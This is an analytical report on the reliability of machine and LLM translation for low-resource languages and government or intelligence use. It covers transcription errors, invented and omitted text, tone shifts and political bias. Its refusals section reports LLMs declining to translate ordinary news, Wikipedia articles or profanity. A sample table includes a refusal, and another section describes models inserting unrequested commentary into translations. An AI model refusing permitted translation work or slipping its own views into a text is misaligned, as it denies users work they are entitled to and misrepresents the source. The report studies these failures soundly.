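A change of script can be enough to make a model fail. Tajik is a form of Persian written in the Cyrillic alphabet. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a paper about a Tajik dictionary, reports that when Arnob and Mahi (2026) tested open LLMs on Persian, Dari and Tajik, scores for almost all the models fell sharply on Tajik script, to as low as 1 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. The paper also reports that software can match Tajik words and short phrases to their Persian equivalents with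 98–99% accuracy, so converting the script before translating might recover much of the loss.

Models handle Persian itself better, but *MELAC* (2025), which tested general ability in Persian rather than translation, found that even the leading models did worse on tasks specific to Iran. A translator needs some of the knowledge these tasks require, for instance to recognize that a polite refusal of payment is a ritual.

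### Speech

Most systems transcribe speech and then translate the transcript. The usual measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) gives typical rates of 1–3% for clean read speech, 5–10% or more for spontaneous speech, and 20–50% for several people talking at varying distances from the microphone. These figures are mostly for English, and the last group probably comes closest to recordings from a bugged room. If errors fell at random, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed correctly 82% of the time at a 2% error rate, 60% at 5% and only 3% at 30%.

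*VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, a major language of southern India, shows that one wrongly transcribed word can change an LLM's answer. The transcription software's error rate was about 30%. In one question it replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the LLM answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Overall, automatic transcripts made the answers worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%.

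In the same test, translation appeared to do more harm than transcription. The average score for answers was 3.63 when the LLM had the correct Telugu text and 2.74 when it had a machine translation of that text. With automatic transcription followed by machine translation, the average was between 2.44 and 2.80.

Transcription errors are also hard to spot. In Vietnamese, *PiDA* (2026) found that most wrong words came from systematic confusions between similar sounds rather than random noise. Such an error can produce a real word, which a translation model trained on clean text translates like any other. Missing punctuation can also reduce translation quality. *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026) reports that restoring punctuation before translation raised a Nepali–English system's BLEU score by 4.9 points.

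One alternative is to translate the audio directly, without a transcript. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test on Nigerian languages including Hausa and Yoruba, found that direct systems and LLMs that accept audio consistently beat the two-step approach. But *PiDA* cites recent benchmarks in which two-step systems often match or beat direct ones. Direct systems usually need recordings paired with translations, which are even scarcer than translated text. They also leave no transcript for a linguist to check against the recording, which is a drawback when a report depends on one sentence.

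### Are these languages beyond AI?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues that AI cannot meet warzone language needs, partly because training data is scarce. It says Swahili, for example, lacks sufficient data despite having 200 million speakers. But Meta's researchers put Swahili above their million-pair threshold, and it belongs to the group whose scores rose so much with a store of past translations. The essay also argues that flexible word order in Turkic languages "overwhelms" AI. Word order makes these languages harder to translate but doesn't put them out of reach. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) found that distance between languages matters less as models grow. When the two languages were not close relatives, small open models scored 0.105 lower on COMET (on a scale of roughly 0 to 1), while large ones scored 0.049 lower.

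The type of text may matter as much as the language. In the same study, average BLEU was 39.5 for legal texts and 12.4 for literature, although the language pairs differed. English–Kazakh literary translation scored between 1.3 and 3.3, which Sayeedi and colleagues consider unusable. A government decree is closer to the legal texts, while a sermon or private letter full of allusion is closer to the literary ones.

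The essay's claims about speech are better supported. It cites a study in which speech recognition was 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate for non-American accents of English, even though English has more training data than any other language. The essay is also right that machine output in languages with little training data is not good enough to report from directly. If three sentences in ten are badly wrong, an analyst can probably still tell a message about troop movements from one about a football match, but can't safely quote either.

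The essay's remedy is to train more military linguists, who are scarce. Fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had professional-level language skills in 2016, and in 2023 only three of the US Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met their language target. Israel's army plans to recruit more language specialists after the war in Gaza, according to the head of its intelligence language school. Where an agency has only one or two people who know a scarce language, these results suggest assigning them to recordings and dialect messages first and leaving the initial pass over official statements to the machine.

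## Invented, omitted and refused text in translation

A bad machine translation may be clumsy but still convey the speaker's point, or the system may have invented it. Invented text can lead an analyst to pursue something nobody said, and it often reads better than a clumsy translation.

The table shows eight ways a translation of the same fictional message can fail. The original message means "Colonel Haddad will not return to the border post before 15 March."

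| Failure | What the system writes |
|---|---|
| Detached output | The hotel is a short walk from the beach. |
| Wrong detail | Colonel Haddad will return to the border post before 15 March. |
| Added explanation | Colonel Haddad will not return to the border post before 15 March, which suggests that he is under arrest. |
| Omission | Colonel Haddad will not return to the border post. |
| Repetition | Colonel Haddad will not return to the border post the border post the border post |
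| Wrong language | El coronel Haddad no volverá al puesto fronterizo antes del 15 de marzo. |
| Answer instead of a translation | Understood. Who will command the post until then? |
| Refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with messages about military personnel. |

The wrong detail could also be a name ("Colonel Hamdan") or a number ("25 March"). Anyone who reads English will notice the repetition, the Spanish and the refusal, but the wrong detail, the added explanation and the omission produce ordinary sentences. In this example, the omission turns a delay into a permanent departure.

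The types overlap, since dropping a "not" is an omission that produces a wrong detail. Researchers also disagree about which types to call hallucination. Some count refusals and output in the wrong language, and many leave out omissions, so published hallucination rates are often not comparable.

### Why models invent text

Bayes' rule shows how the source text and a model's sense of likely wording combine when it chooses the next word:

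P(next word | source, output so far) ∝ P(next word | output so far) × P(source | next word, output so far)

The first factor on the right is how likely the word is at that point in ordinary text. The second is how well the word accounts for the source. A network doesn't calculate them separately, but the formula shows what happens when the source provides little information.

Suppose a system has written "The convoy left for", and the next word in the Arabic is Jayrud, a small Syrian town. In ordinary text, "Damascus" might follow those words 300 times as often as "Jayrud". If the model knows the Arabic name well, the evidence from the source might favor Jayrud by 3,000 to 1, which makes Jayrud 10 times as likely as Damascus overall. If the name was rare in the training text, that evidence might favor Jayrud by only 10 to 1, which makes Damascus 30 times as likely. These made-up numbers show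 why the errors look so natural. When the source gives the model less evidence, its output depends more on which words are common in ordinary text.

The wrong word then becomes part of the "output so far", so later words tend to fit it. When the signal from the source is weak from the start, the whole sentence can drift away from the source text.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this account. It compared a large NMT system with SMaLL100, a model about one thirty-sixth the size, trained to imitate it. SMaLL100 has a smaller decoder (the part that writes the output), so it relies more on the source text. After small changes to source text in low-resource languages, SMaLL100 hallucinated on 0.21% of sentences and the large system on 0.30%. But SMaLL100 had also trained on equal amounts of text for every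 language pair, which could explain the gap. A mid-sized model from the large system's family had a lower rate than either, 0.08%.

An LLM can also fail by not treating the text as something to translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that starts translation. They used software that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of separate "features", and narrowed 1,004 candidates to 45 that all pushed the model in nearly the same direction.

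Switching off such features in one layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. Doubling the strength of a single feature cut the rate from 19% to 10% for English–Chinese and from 42% to 29% for English–Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only English–Chinese examples. Their count of hallucinations includes empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language, which one would expect from a model that never started the task. The finding held for a larger Gemma model but not for Meta's Llama models, so it may not apply to the commercial LLMs that agencies use.

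### How often it happens

Guerreiro and colleagues did the first broad survey, covering more than 100 translation directions. They tested Meta's M2M-100 family of neural machine translation systems, SMaLL100 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

One experiment in 31 languages used only the fifth of the sentences that the systems translated best, all of which every system had translated acceptably. The researchers misspelled words, changed capital letters or put a common word at the front, then counted how often the translation collapsed. It did so in 0.3% of cases or fewer on average for every system and level of language resources, and almost never in high-resource languages. This is reassuring for anyone translating badly typed chat messages, but it may not hold for sentences that are harder to translate.

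Results were worse on unaltered text, where hallucination rates went well above 10% in some directions, mostly in low-resource pairs and in translation out of English. ChatGPT failed in different ways from the NMT systems. It wrote in the wrong language, added text or did not translate at all.

Newer models still struggle with low-resource languages, including when translating into English. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined LLM translations from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Medical conversations were translated worst, and in many cases the output for the whole set was invented. Some of it was random, some was on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some translated the sentence and then added more text. A few outputs were based on a single key word.

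Many of the inventions had religious themes, probably because the training data included Bible translations. Others were racist, aggressive or violent. Violent inventions could be especially harmful in triage, because an analyst scanning for threats would mark a harmless message as relevant and might suspect its author.

The most quoted figures for well-resourced languages come from HalloMTBench, a benchmark by Alibaba researchers. Slator's trade-press report *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* gives hallucination rates from 33% to nearly 60% for 17 LLMs, but doesn't mention that the researchers had picked the sentences because an LLM had already failed on them.

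*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set drawn from about four million English sentences. Four LLMs each translated every sentence into one of 11 languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three LLM judges screened these, and professional linguists checked those that at least two judges had flagged. They confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or roughly one in 3,000 translations. The 17 models then translated the sentences behind those cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate on these sentences, at 33%, most of the others were below 58%, and the small model Seed-X-PPO-7B reached 84%.

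The 33% rate comes from sentences chosen because a model had failed on them, so one in 3,000 is closer to an everyday rate. That figure is probably too low, though, because the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged. The judges later matched the linguists' labels on 94% of the invented additions and nearly all of the other types, but only in cases they had already caught, so this is little evidence about the ones they missed. The benchmark also doesn't count omissions or wrong details that replace correct ones, although Slator lists omission among its categories. The ranking of the 17 models should also be treated with some caution, because two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished in the top three.

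In the unselected data, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. Short texts give a model little information, as the formula would suggest, and radio messages and chat lines are often that short. The researchers suspect that the model loses track of the source in long texts.

The models also failed in different ways. Invented additions made up 69% of the hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while about two thirds of those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, for example Chinese instead of Japanese. For an agency translating into English, invented additions matter more, because an analyst will notice text in the wrong language but may miss an addition. The benchmark tested only translation out of English, in 11 directions, and its models date from 2025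 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how often a current system invents text in English.

### Small additions

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) sorts additions by how far they depart from the source: endless repetition, fully detached text, partly detached text, and "minimally detached" text, which is a correct translation with a couple of extra words. Vasileva and Sim work at Language Weaver, the machine translation business of RWS.

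In one of their examples, an English sentence warns that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" is a grave threat to peace. The Dutch translation attributes the program to North Korea. The English sentence names no country, and the model supplied a likely one, which the context might or might not support. Iran would also have fitted, and an analyst who found the Dutch sentence in a translated speech would report that the speaker had accused North Korea.

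Adding words sometimes improves a translation. Vasileva and Sim found models that expanded "NSW" to New South Wales, translated the British "A&E" as the Italian for emergency room, and rendered "Al's" in "Al's was around the corner" as Al's shop. Human translators do the same when readers would otherwise be confused. Other additions were wrong but harmless, such as describing a "view of the sea" as breathtaking. Someone who can read the source has to check whether it supports each addition.

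LLMs also add unwanted text to their translations. For *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) collected 792,000 translations from 12 open LLMs across 22 language pairs, using a prompt that gave only the text and the names of the two languages. Simple software flagged explanations or text in the wrong language in 3% to 97% of outputs, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 3 had the highest rate, but asking it to output only the translation cut that rate from 97% to 3%. The same request cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 61% to 3%.

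For most of the models, the rate of flagged translations stopped falling at around 3% to 4%. Some of these may be false alarms, since the software searched for words like "explanation", which can belong in a translation.

By a rough estimate, explanations made up a third of the unwanted text, alternative translations 15% and off-topic replies 12%, including one in which the model introduced itself as an AI assistant. Removing this material afterwards is difficult. When Qian and Scherrer gave three newer LLMs 1,100 of these outputs and asked each to extract only the translation, all three agreed on just 41%.

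A comment that a model adds to a translation is much worse when it reads as part of the text, because it is harder to spot than one in the model's own voice. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world and has been testing LLMs as translators, describes this happening with government statements in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. As an illustration, it gives a Russian statement that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, to which an LLM might add a sentence calling this a false claim that Russia uses to justify an unprovoked invasion. GDELT says that models rarely set such comments apart from the text.

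The added comment may be accurate, but an analyst would read it as an extraordinary admission by Moscow. Software that searches for changes in official language would also flag it, and staff would lose time before someone checked the Russian original. GDELT gives no rates, names no models and presents the example as hypothetical, so its account shows the type of failure but not how common it is. GDELT also reports that LLMs rewrite the tone of statements, which can happen even when they add no sentences.

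### Refusals

GDELT also complains that LLMs routinely refuse to translate mainstream news articles because the story conflicts with the values of the company that built the model. Older systems attempted everything, even if the result was close to gibberish. There is independent evidence for this complaint, though refusal rates vary enormously with the text and the model.

Refusals are rare on ordinary sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation among Slavic languages, found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of the test sentences and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. All the blocked sentences touched on subjects such as manslaughter, drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. Blocking also depended on the target language. The filter allowed "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but not into Czech.

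Models refuse to translate social media text more often. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8% of requests on two collections of user posts. It refused more when instructed to keep the swearing, which is a problem for agencies whose analysts need the swearing to judge how angry a speaker is. Vasileva and Sim list vulgar language, threats and copyrighted material among the reasons that models give for refusing.

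A model may also refuse because of the language itself. *Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages* (2025) counted 21% of responses as direct refusals and another 20% as too short to be attempts. The rate varied widely by model and was 8% for the reasoning model o4-mini.

Models may refuse even to copy text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that would not repeat Wikipedia articles word for word, citing length, content rules, misinformation or legal risk, and that applied these reasons inconsistently. A second request might therefore succeed where the first failed, and a refusal is weak evidence that the text is dangerous.

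Filters that react to explosives, killings and threats remove the texts an intelligence agency is looking for, so the missing texts are not a random sample. An analyst reading one document at a time would see the refusal and ask for a translator. If software combines hundreds of articles into one summary, the summary may not show that three of them came back as blanks or refusals.

Using a model built for translation can reduce refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which translated abusive posts so that an English classifier could sort them, a translation-tuned model refused less often than the safety-tuned Llama 3 in every language tested.

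At WMT26, Vasileva presented a test set for refusal, added text and hallucination in *"I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That"*, according to the programme on Machine Translate. Such challenge sets consist of texts likely to cause these problems, so scores on this one will not show how often they occur in everyday translation.

### What automatic checks catch

Software can look for invented text without a reference translation, and the methods fall into a few families.

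One way to detect invented text is to use data from inside the translation model. Methods such as ALTI+ estimate how much each source word and each word already written contributed to the next one, and flag sentences where the source contributed little. A method that needs less computation uses the probability the model gave its own output, and Vasileva and Sim cite earlier work in which this was the best overall detector for NMT. Both methods need data from the model while it runs, which a company selling access to an LLM may not provide. They are also weak at detecting errors the model gave a high probability, such as a wrong but familiar place name in a familiar kind of sentence.

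Other methods compare meanings. A tool such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, which should be close together if the two texts mean the same. This works for detached output, because a sentence about a hotel and one about a colonel end up far apart. Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate for detecting small additions that stay on topic, because a couple of extra words hardly change the numbers.

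Checking word by word is more sensitive. Vasileva and Sim used a word aligner, software that pairs each word of the translation with its counterpart in the source, and flagged any run of two or more words without a counterpart. They compared this method with a quality-estimation model trained further on planted additions, on 197 English–Italian segments, 22 of which contained small additions.

| Method | Additions found (of 22) | False alarms |
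|---|---|---|
| Quality-estimation model | 4 | 0 |
| Word aligner | 17 | 59 |

Every alarm the quality-estimation model raised was correct, but it missed most of the additions. The aligner found most of the additions, though a reviewer had to read 76 flagged segments to find 17. The five it missed were all single words, and lowering the threshold to one word produced too many false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages, as when English "get" becomes three words in Italian.

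Results on the company's other test sets ranged from near perfect to poor, so an agency would need to test such a tool on its own traffic. The aligner had extra training on English–Italian, and Vasileva and Sim expect alignment to work less well in low-resource languages.

An aligner can also look for omissions by searching for source words that have no counterpart in the translation. HalOmi, a common test set for both problems, has 2,865 human-labelled translations in 18 directions, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which used it to test another aligner. Wrong details are probably the hardest errors for this method to detect. If "Hamdan" replaces "Haddad", or 25 replaces 15, every word in both texts still has a counterpart.

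The remaining option is to have a second model check the translation. An LLM judge can compare the two texts in detail, but it often has the same weaknesses as the first model. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading systems get wrong. For each example, a person wrote a correct translation and rules describing the specific mistake to look for.

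On a subset of 911 texts, 28% to 36% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations satisfied all the rules, depending on which LLM checked them. Yet when six LLMs judged overall quality without the rules, five scored GPT-5.6 Sol above the human translations. The human translations had to pass the rules to be included in the collection, which favors them, but separate annotators also rated them above every system in their comparison.

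Once the judges had the rules, they agreed much more closely with one another and with people. This suggests asking judges narrow questions, such as whether the translation names a country that the source does not, rather than whether it is good. But someone has to know which questions to ask, and when LLMs wrote their own rules before translating, their average pass rate rose only from 7% to 13%, compared with 90% with the human rules.

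Models used to check translations are least dependable in the languages where agencies need them most. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, used LLMs to translate harmful requests into many languages and another LLM to check that the meaning had survived. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A simpler check, which searched for English phrases typical of refusals, had already missed a refusal written in Swahili.

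## Shifts in tone and political framing

A tone shift is a change in the force, politeness or slant of a text whose facts stay the same. It can mislead the reader about how angry, friendly or committed the speaker was, even if the translation omits nothing and adds nothing. Readers can sometimes spot an invented sentence because it doesn't fit its surroundings, but a protest translated slightly too mildly still fits, so someone who can't read the source text has almost no chance of noticing the change.

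### Why diplomatic wording matters

Governments show how strongly they object largely through their choice of verb. In rough order of severity, a foreign ministry may note an event, regret it, deplore it or condemn it, and adverbs such as "strongly" add further degrees. Other ministries compare each statement with earlier ones, so a change from "regrets" to "deplores" may be the only new information in it. The UN General Assembly recorded in 2001 that "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval, so translating it as "welcomes" would wrongly report support.

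Degrees of diplomatic protest don't match neatly between languages. China's foreign ministry often uses a phrase that literally means "strongly dissatisfied", which its own English versions commonly render as "strongly deplores". A literal translation would make the same protest sound milder.

Diplomats also use vague wording on purpose, as NATO's translators point out. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242, from 1967, calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which leaves open whether it means all of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which reads more naturally as all of them. Russian and Chinese have no articles, so anyone translating from them into English must choose whether to add "the", and either choice may settle a point the speaker left open.

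Forms of address carry information too. A Russian official who switches from the formal *vy* to the familiar *ty* with a foreign counterpart is being either friendly or insulting, but English has only "you". A speaker may also drop a president's title to suggest that the president is illegitimate.

Place names can amount to territorial claims. Russian officials call the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut by its Soviet-era name, Artyomovsk. A system that translates this as "Bakhmut" helps an analyst find the city on a map but removes the claim. Some signals disappear even in an accurate translation. Russian speakers say either *v Ukraine* or *na Ukraine*, and the first, which Kyiv prefers, treats Ukraine more clearly as a state, but both become "in Ukraine" in English.

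Suppose a foreign ministry comments on a neighbor's naval exercises a month after it merely "noted" similar ones. The table shows three possible translations of one invented sentence from that comment.

| Version | English text | What another ministry would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The ministry regrets the exercises and reserves the right to respond. | The objection is a step stronger than last month. The embassy should find out what changed. |
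| Softened | The ministry is following the exercises and may respond. | Nothing has changed, so nobody needs to do anything. |
| Sharpened | The ministry condemns the exercises and stands ready to respond. | A serious dispute has begun. The armed forces need a warning, and the reply should be equally strong. |

All three versions report that the exercises took place, that the ministry commented, and that it may respond. The sharpened version could do more damage, because a strong reply might start the dispute that the translation suggested. But someone would probably check it before replying. The softened version looks routine, so the mistake is likely to stay in the file.

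### Fluency against fidelity

The GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* contrasts today's machine translation with the work of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service and BBC Monitoring, the US and British services that translated foreign broadcasts for their governments for decades. Their translators revised drafts repeatedly and put fidelity to the source text ahead of readability, because the whole significance of a statement might depend on the difference between "no" and "never". Stilted diplomatic language should also stay stilted in translation, because its measured wording shows which subjects the speaker considers most sensitive.

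MT developers mostly have in mind customers who want text that is easy to read. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) counted relative clauses and clauses joined by "and" in English translations from Japanese, because frequent use of them may come from copying Japanese syntax and make the English harder to read. That is a sensible concern for most readers, but for someone studying an official statement, the long chain of clauses may be part of the evidence.

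The GDELT Project reports that LLMs often change the tone of text about certain subjects. For example, they expand "Biden" to "US President Biden" and "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies". Both changes are factually correct and make the text clearer to a foreign reader, but a series of them can make a speech attacking Biden read as neutral or even favorable. In a more extreme case, the models rewrote Kremlin statements so that they praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin. An analyst would probably find that version suspicious but accept the politer wording for "Bidenomics". GDELT does not report how often these changes occur.

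The argument for fidelity is strong, but fidelity to a speaker's meaning can require departing from the words. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who can't finish it might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might show hesitation by saying "It is possible". A literal translation turns that hesitation into agreement. Ideally, an agency would get both the literal words and a note on their likely meaning, which a single line of fluent English can't easily provide.

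Machine translation can make a text milder or harsher, as it did with social media posts about the war in Gaza that began in 2023. The translation tool on X, which ran on Google Translate, rendered a girl's Arabic plea "Uncle, they are shooting at us" as "Uncle, they beat us up", which describes much less severe violence. In a post by Israel's national security minister, the tool rendered a dead man's nickname, a Hebrew word for a dark-skinned person, as an English racial slur. Some hours later, the translation of that post showed the nickname itself, but another post with the same word still had a dated racial term, which suggests that someone had changed the first translation by hand. Cases like these became known because they caused public anger, so they can't show how often such errors occur.

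GDELT also reports that new systems may translate the same text differently each time, with one word changing from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" between runs. For tone, such instability may be worse than a constant bias. If a system always softened "deplores" to "regrets", a ministry could still see when a foreign government's language hardened, but if the verb varies by run, the ministry may see changes that never happened. Replacing the model could also make a government appear to moderate its language when only the agency's software had changed.

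### The pull toward neutral politeness

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured how much of a writer's politeness, intimacy and formality translation preserves. They used three collections of online text, each rated by native speakers for one of these qualities. The politeness collection contains discussions between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024 on its 0–1 scale, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.465.

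The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each language on these ratings. Six systems then translated the texts, and the scoring models rated the originals and the translations. The measure of success was the correlation between the two sets of scores:

style alignment = correlation(score of the original in its own language, score of the translation in the new language)

A value of 1 would mean that the translations varied in politeness in exact proportion to the originals. Google Translate had the highest average, 0.58. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model were close behind, while two smaller models did much worse. Even a perfect translator would score below 1 because the scoring models make errors, so 0.58 probably overstates the loss.

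The main finding was that translations cluster around neutral politeness. The standard deviation of politeness scores for texts translated from English was 0.17 in Spanish, 0.09 in Japanese and 0.13 in Chinese, compared with 0.23, 0.20 and 0.20 for texts by native speakers. Very rude and very polite sentences were fairly common in the native texts but rare in the translations.

Some of this narrowing may come from the scoring models, which could be less certain about translated text and so give it middling scores. The spread figures are also for translation out of English, while agencies mostly need translation into English, which preserved style better. GPT-4's alignment for politeness was 0.61 into English and 0.39 into Japanese. The systems tested are now old, and the study did not test warnings or threats, which a tendency to move toward the middle would affect most.

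Ordinary quality scores don't detect flattened tone. Havaldar and colleagues compared style alignment with two quality scores, CometKiwi and GEMBA, the second of which prompts an LLM to judge translations. The two scores agreed strongly with each other, but neither had a significant positive correlation with style alignment for any system. An agency that chooses its MT system by quality score could therefore buy one that flattens tone.

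A wider test looked at stance, the attitude a text takes to a named target, such as a government or a treaty. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, adapted two standard statistical tests to check whether translation shifts stance systematically. One is McNemar's test, which considers only the texts whose stance changed:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of texts that went from critical to favorable, and c is the number that went the other way. If, out of 1,000 statements, 40 become favorable and 15 become critical, the result is (40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15), or about 11.4. This is well above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the system leans toward favorable. If 28 become favorable and 27 become critical, the result is close to zero and the system passes, but it has still misrepresented 55 statements. Passing the test is therefore much more reassuring for someone counting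 opinions across thousands of posts than for someone reading one speech.

None of the twelve multilingual models tested reliably preserved stance in every language direction. An agency would need to know how they perform in particular directions, where results may still be good. In earlier work, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) ran three open MT models on five languages and found that translation changed how sentiment software classified the texts, but with no consistent slant.

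Machine translation is also weak on figures of speech, which political speakers often use to make threats. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers per language scored the results from 0 to 3. For overall quality, GPT-5 averaged 2.10, Claude Sonnet 3.7 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 1.84, and the average for all seven was 1.68. References to holidays scored 2.20, idioms 1.65 and puns 1.45. Idioms were also the most likely to be left in English.

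Across the seven models, raters scored fidelity of style slightly higher than fidelity of content (1.90 against 1.79), which suggests that LLMs can reproduce a strong, cheerful tone reasonably well. Marketing copy is probably an easy case, though, because its tone is obvious and models are trained on a great deal of it. The test also covered only translation out of English, and an idiom in a Pashto sermon poses a different problem from an American pun.

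### Whose speeches machines translate worse

The accuracy of translated political texts might also vary with the speaker. Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, using European Parliament speeches that the Parliament's own translators had put into 21 languages. Five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 between every pair of languages in both directions, 420 combinations in total. The researchers scored the output with BLEU and COMET, using the official translations as references.

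Scores for different language pairs aren't comparable, so the researchers ranked the political groups within each pair. The lowest of the eight groups got 0 points and the highest got 7. If a model translated every group equally well, each would average about 3.5 over the 420 pairs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the test:

| Political group | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET |
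|---|---|---|
| United Left / Nordic Green Left (radical left) | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats (center left) | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens / European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (center right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members of no group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

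The three large mainstream groups did best under every model by both BLEU and COMET, and the radical left did worst in nine of the ten combinations of model and score. Members outside any group, many of them from the far right, were also near the bottom, so the models didn't favor the left or the right as a whole. The Greens' position is less certain because they ranked in the middle by BLEU but second to last by COMET.

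Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that ranks exaggerate small differences. For translation into English, Llama-3.1-70B's BLEU score was 39.8 for the radical left and 41.6 for the Socialists. Its scores varied far more by source language, from 33.2 for Lithuanian to 48.7 for Spanish and Romanian.

Different groups also discuss different subjects. Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee attached to each speech to estimate its subject, and found that the group still had a separate effect in most language pairs. Outsiders may also use more unusual language. The official translators may have softened outsiders' more provocative lines, which would lower the score of a faithful machine translation. Automatic scores can't separate these explanations, and they don't show whether the models softened anything. The study is good evidence of a small, consistent difference in measured quality. An agency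 that follows extremist parties should expect slightly worse translations of their speeches, and much worse ones when the language is poorly supported.

Political wording can also affect how individual phrases are translated. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, gave the translation service DeepL closely matched German sentences about the political left and right. DeepL translated the same German verb phrase as "takes precedence over" in the sentence about the left, which placed the freedom of the general public above individual freedom, and as "is prioritised over" in the sentence about the right, which placed individual freedom above social equality. Sharkey argues that the first version makes the left's preference sound natural and the second makes the right's sound like something it imposes. The evidence for this reading is weak, because the two English phrases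 are near-synonyms and the German sentences differed in more than their political terms.

The same paper gives a cleaner, non-political example from a German short story in which a mother cooks for her son in the middle of the night. DeepL translates the son's reaction as "I took it for granted". When Sharkey changed the mother to a father and left the son's sentence alone, DeepL translated it as "I thought it was completely natural". The first version has a hint of guilt that the second lacks. The same mechanism could plausibly make an identical sentence sound more or less hostile depending on which government it is about, though a handful of examples can't show how often that happens.

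### Chinese, American and European models

Agencies in most countries use models from American, Chinese or European companies, and diplomats might reasonably worry that a model's output reflects its home country's views. Most of the evidence on this comes from asking models for judgments, not translations.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared how Chinese and Western models favor one country over another. It traces the bias mainly to post-training, when developers adjust a trained model with selected examples and human feedback, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. The Chinese models differed greatly from one another. On the study's scale, Qwen 2.5 favored China by more than 4 points over Japan, the United States and France, but by only about 1 over Venezuela and Indonesia. Baichuan 2 favored China over Venezuela and Indonesia but slightly disfavored it in comparisons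 with Western countries. Western models disfavored China most in comparisons with countries such as Indonesia and Canada, and least in comparisons with the United States. Testing a model is therefore a better guide to its bias than its country of origin.

*Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) had Chinese and Western models score the same news about Palestine. Western models rated it about 0.11 more subjective on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average difference across all the qualities scored was only 0.03. Chinese models also detected more negative emotion in news about the United States than Western models did in news about China. The two groups scored different articles in that comparison, so the gap may reflect the news rather than the models.

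Fewer studies test translation directly. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) summarizes two. Levit and colleagues (2025) found that models leaned left when translating controversial texts from Hebrew into English and right when translating into Hebrew, though not all did. Smirnov (2026) found that the choice between Russian and Ukrainian changed whether the output made a disputed civil-society document seem legitimate. Smirnov's title refers to "analysis" of such documents, so that result may concern commentary more than translation.

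Gorovaia and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They asked eight models to translate English recipes, writing the requests in 17 languages. Each request replaced the name of the target language with one of four words for another country: "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The recipes included a national dish for each of 16 countries, such as borscht for Ukraine, and plain pancakes as a control. Ten repeats of each combination produced 15,680 responses.

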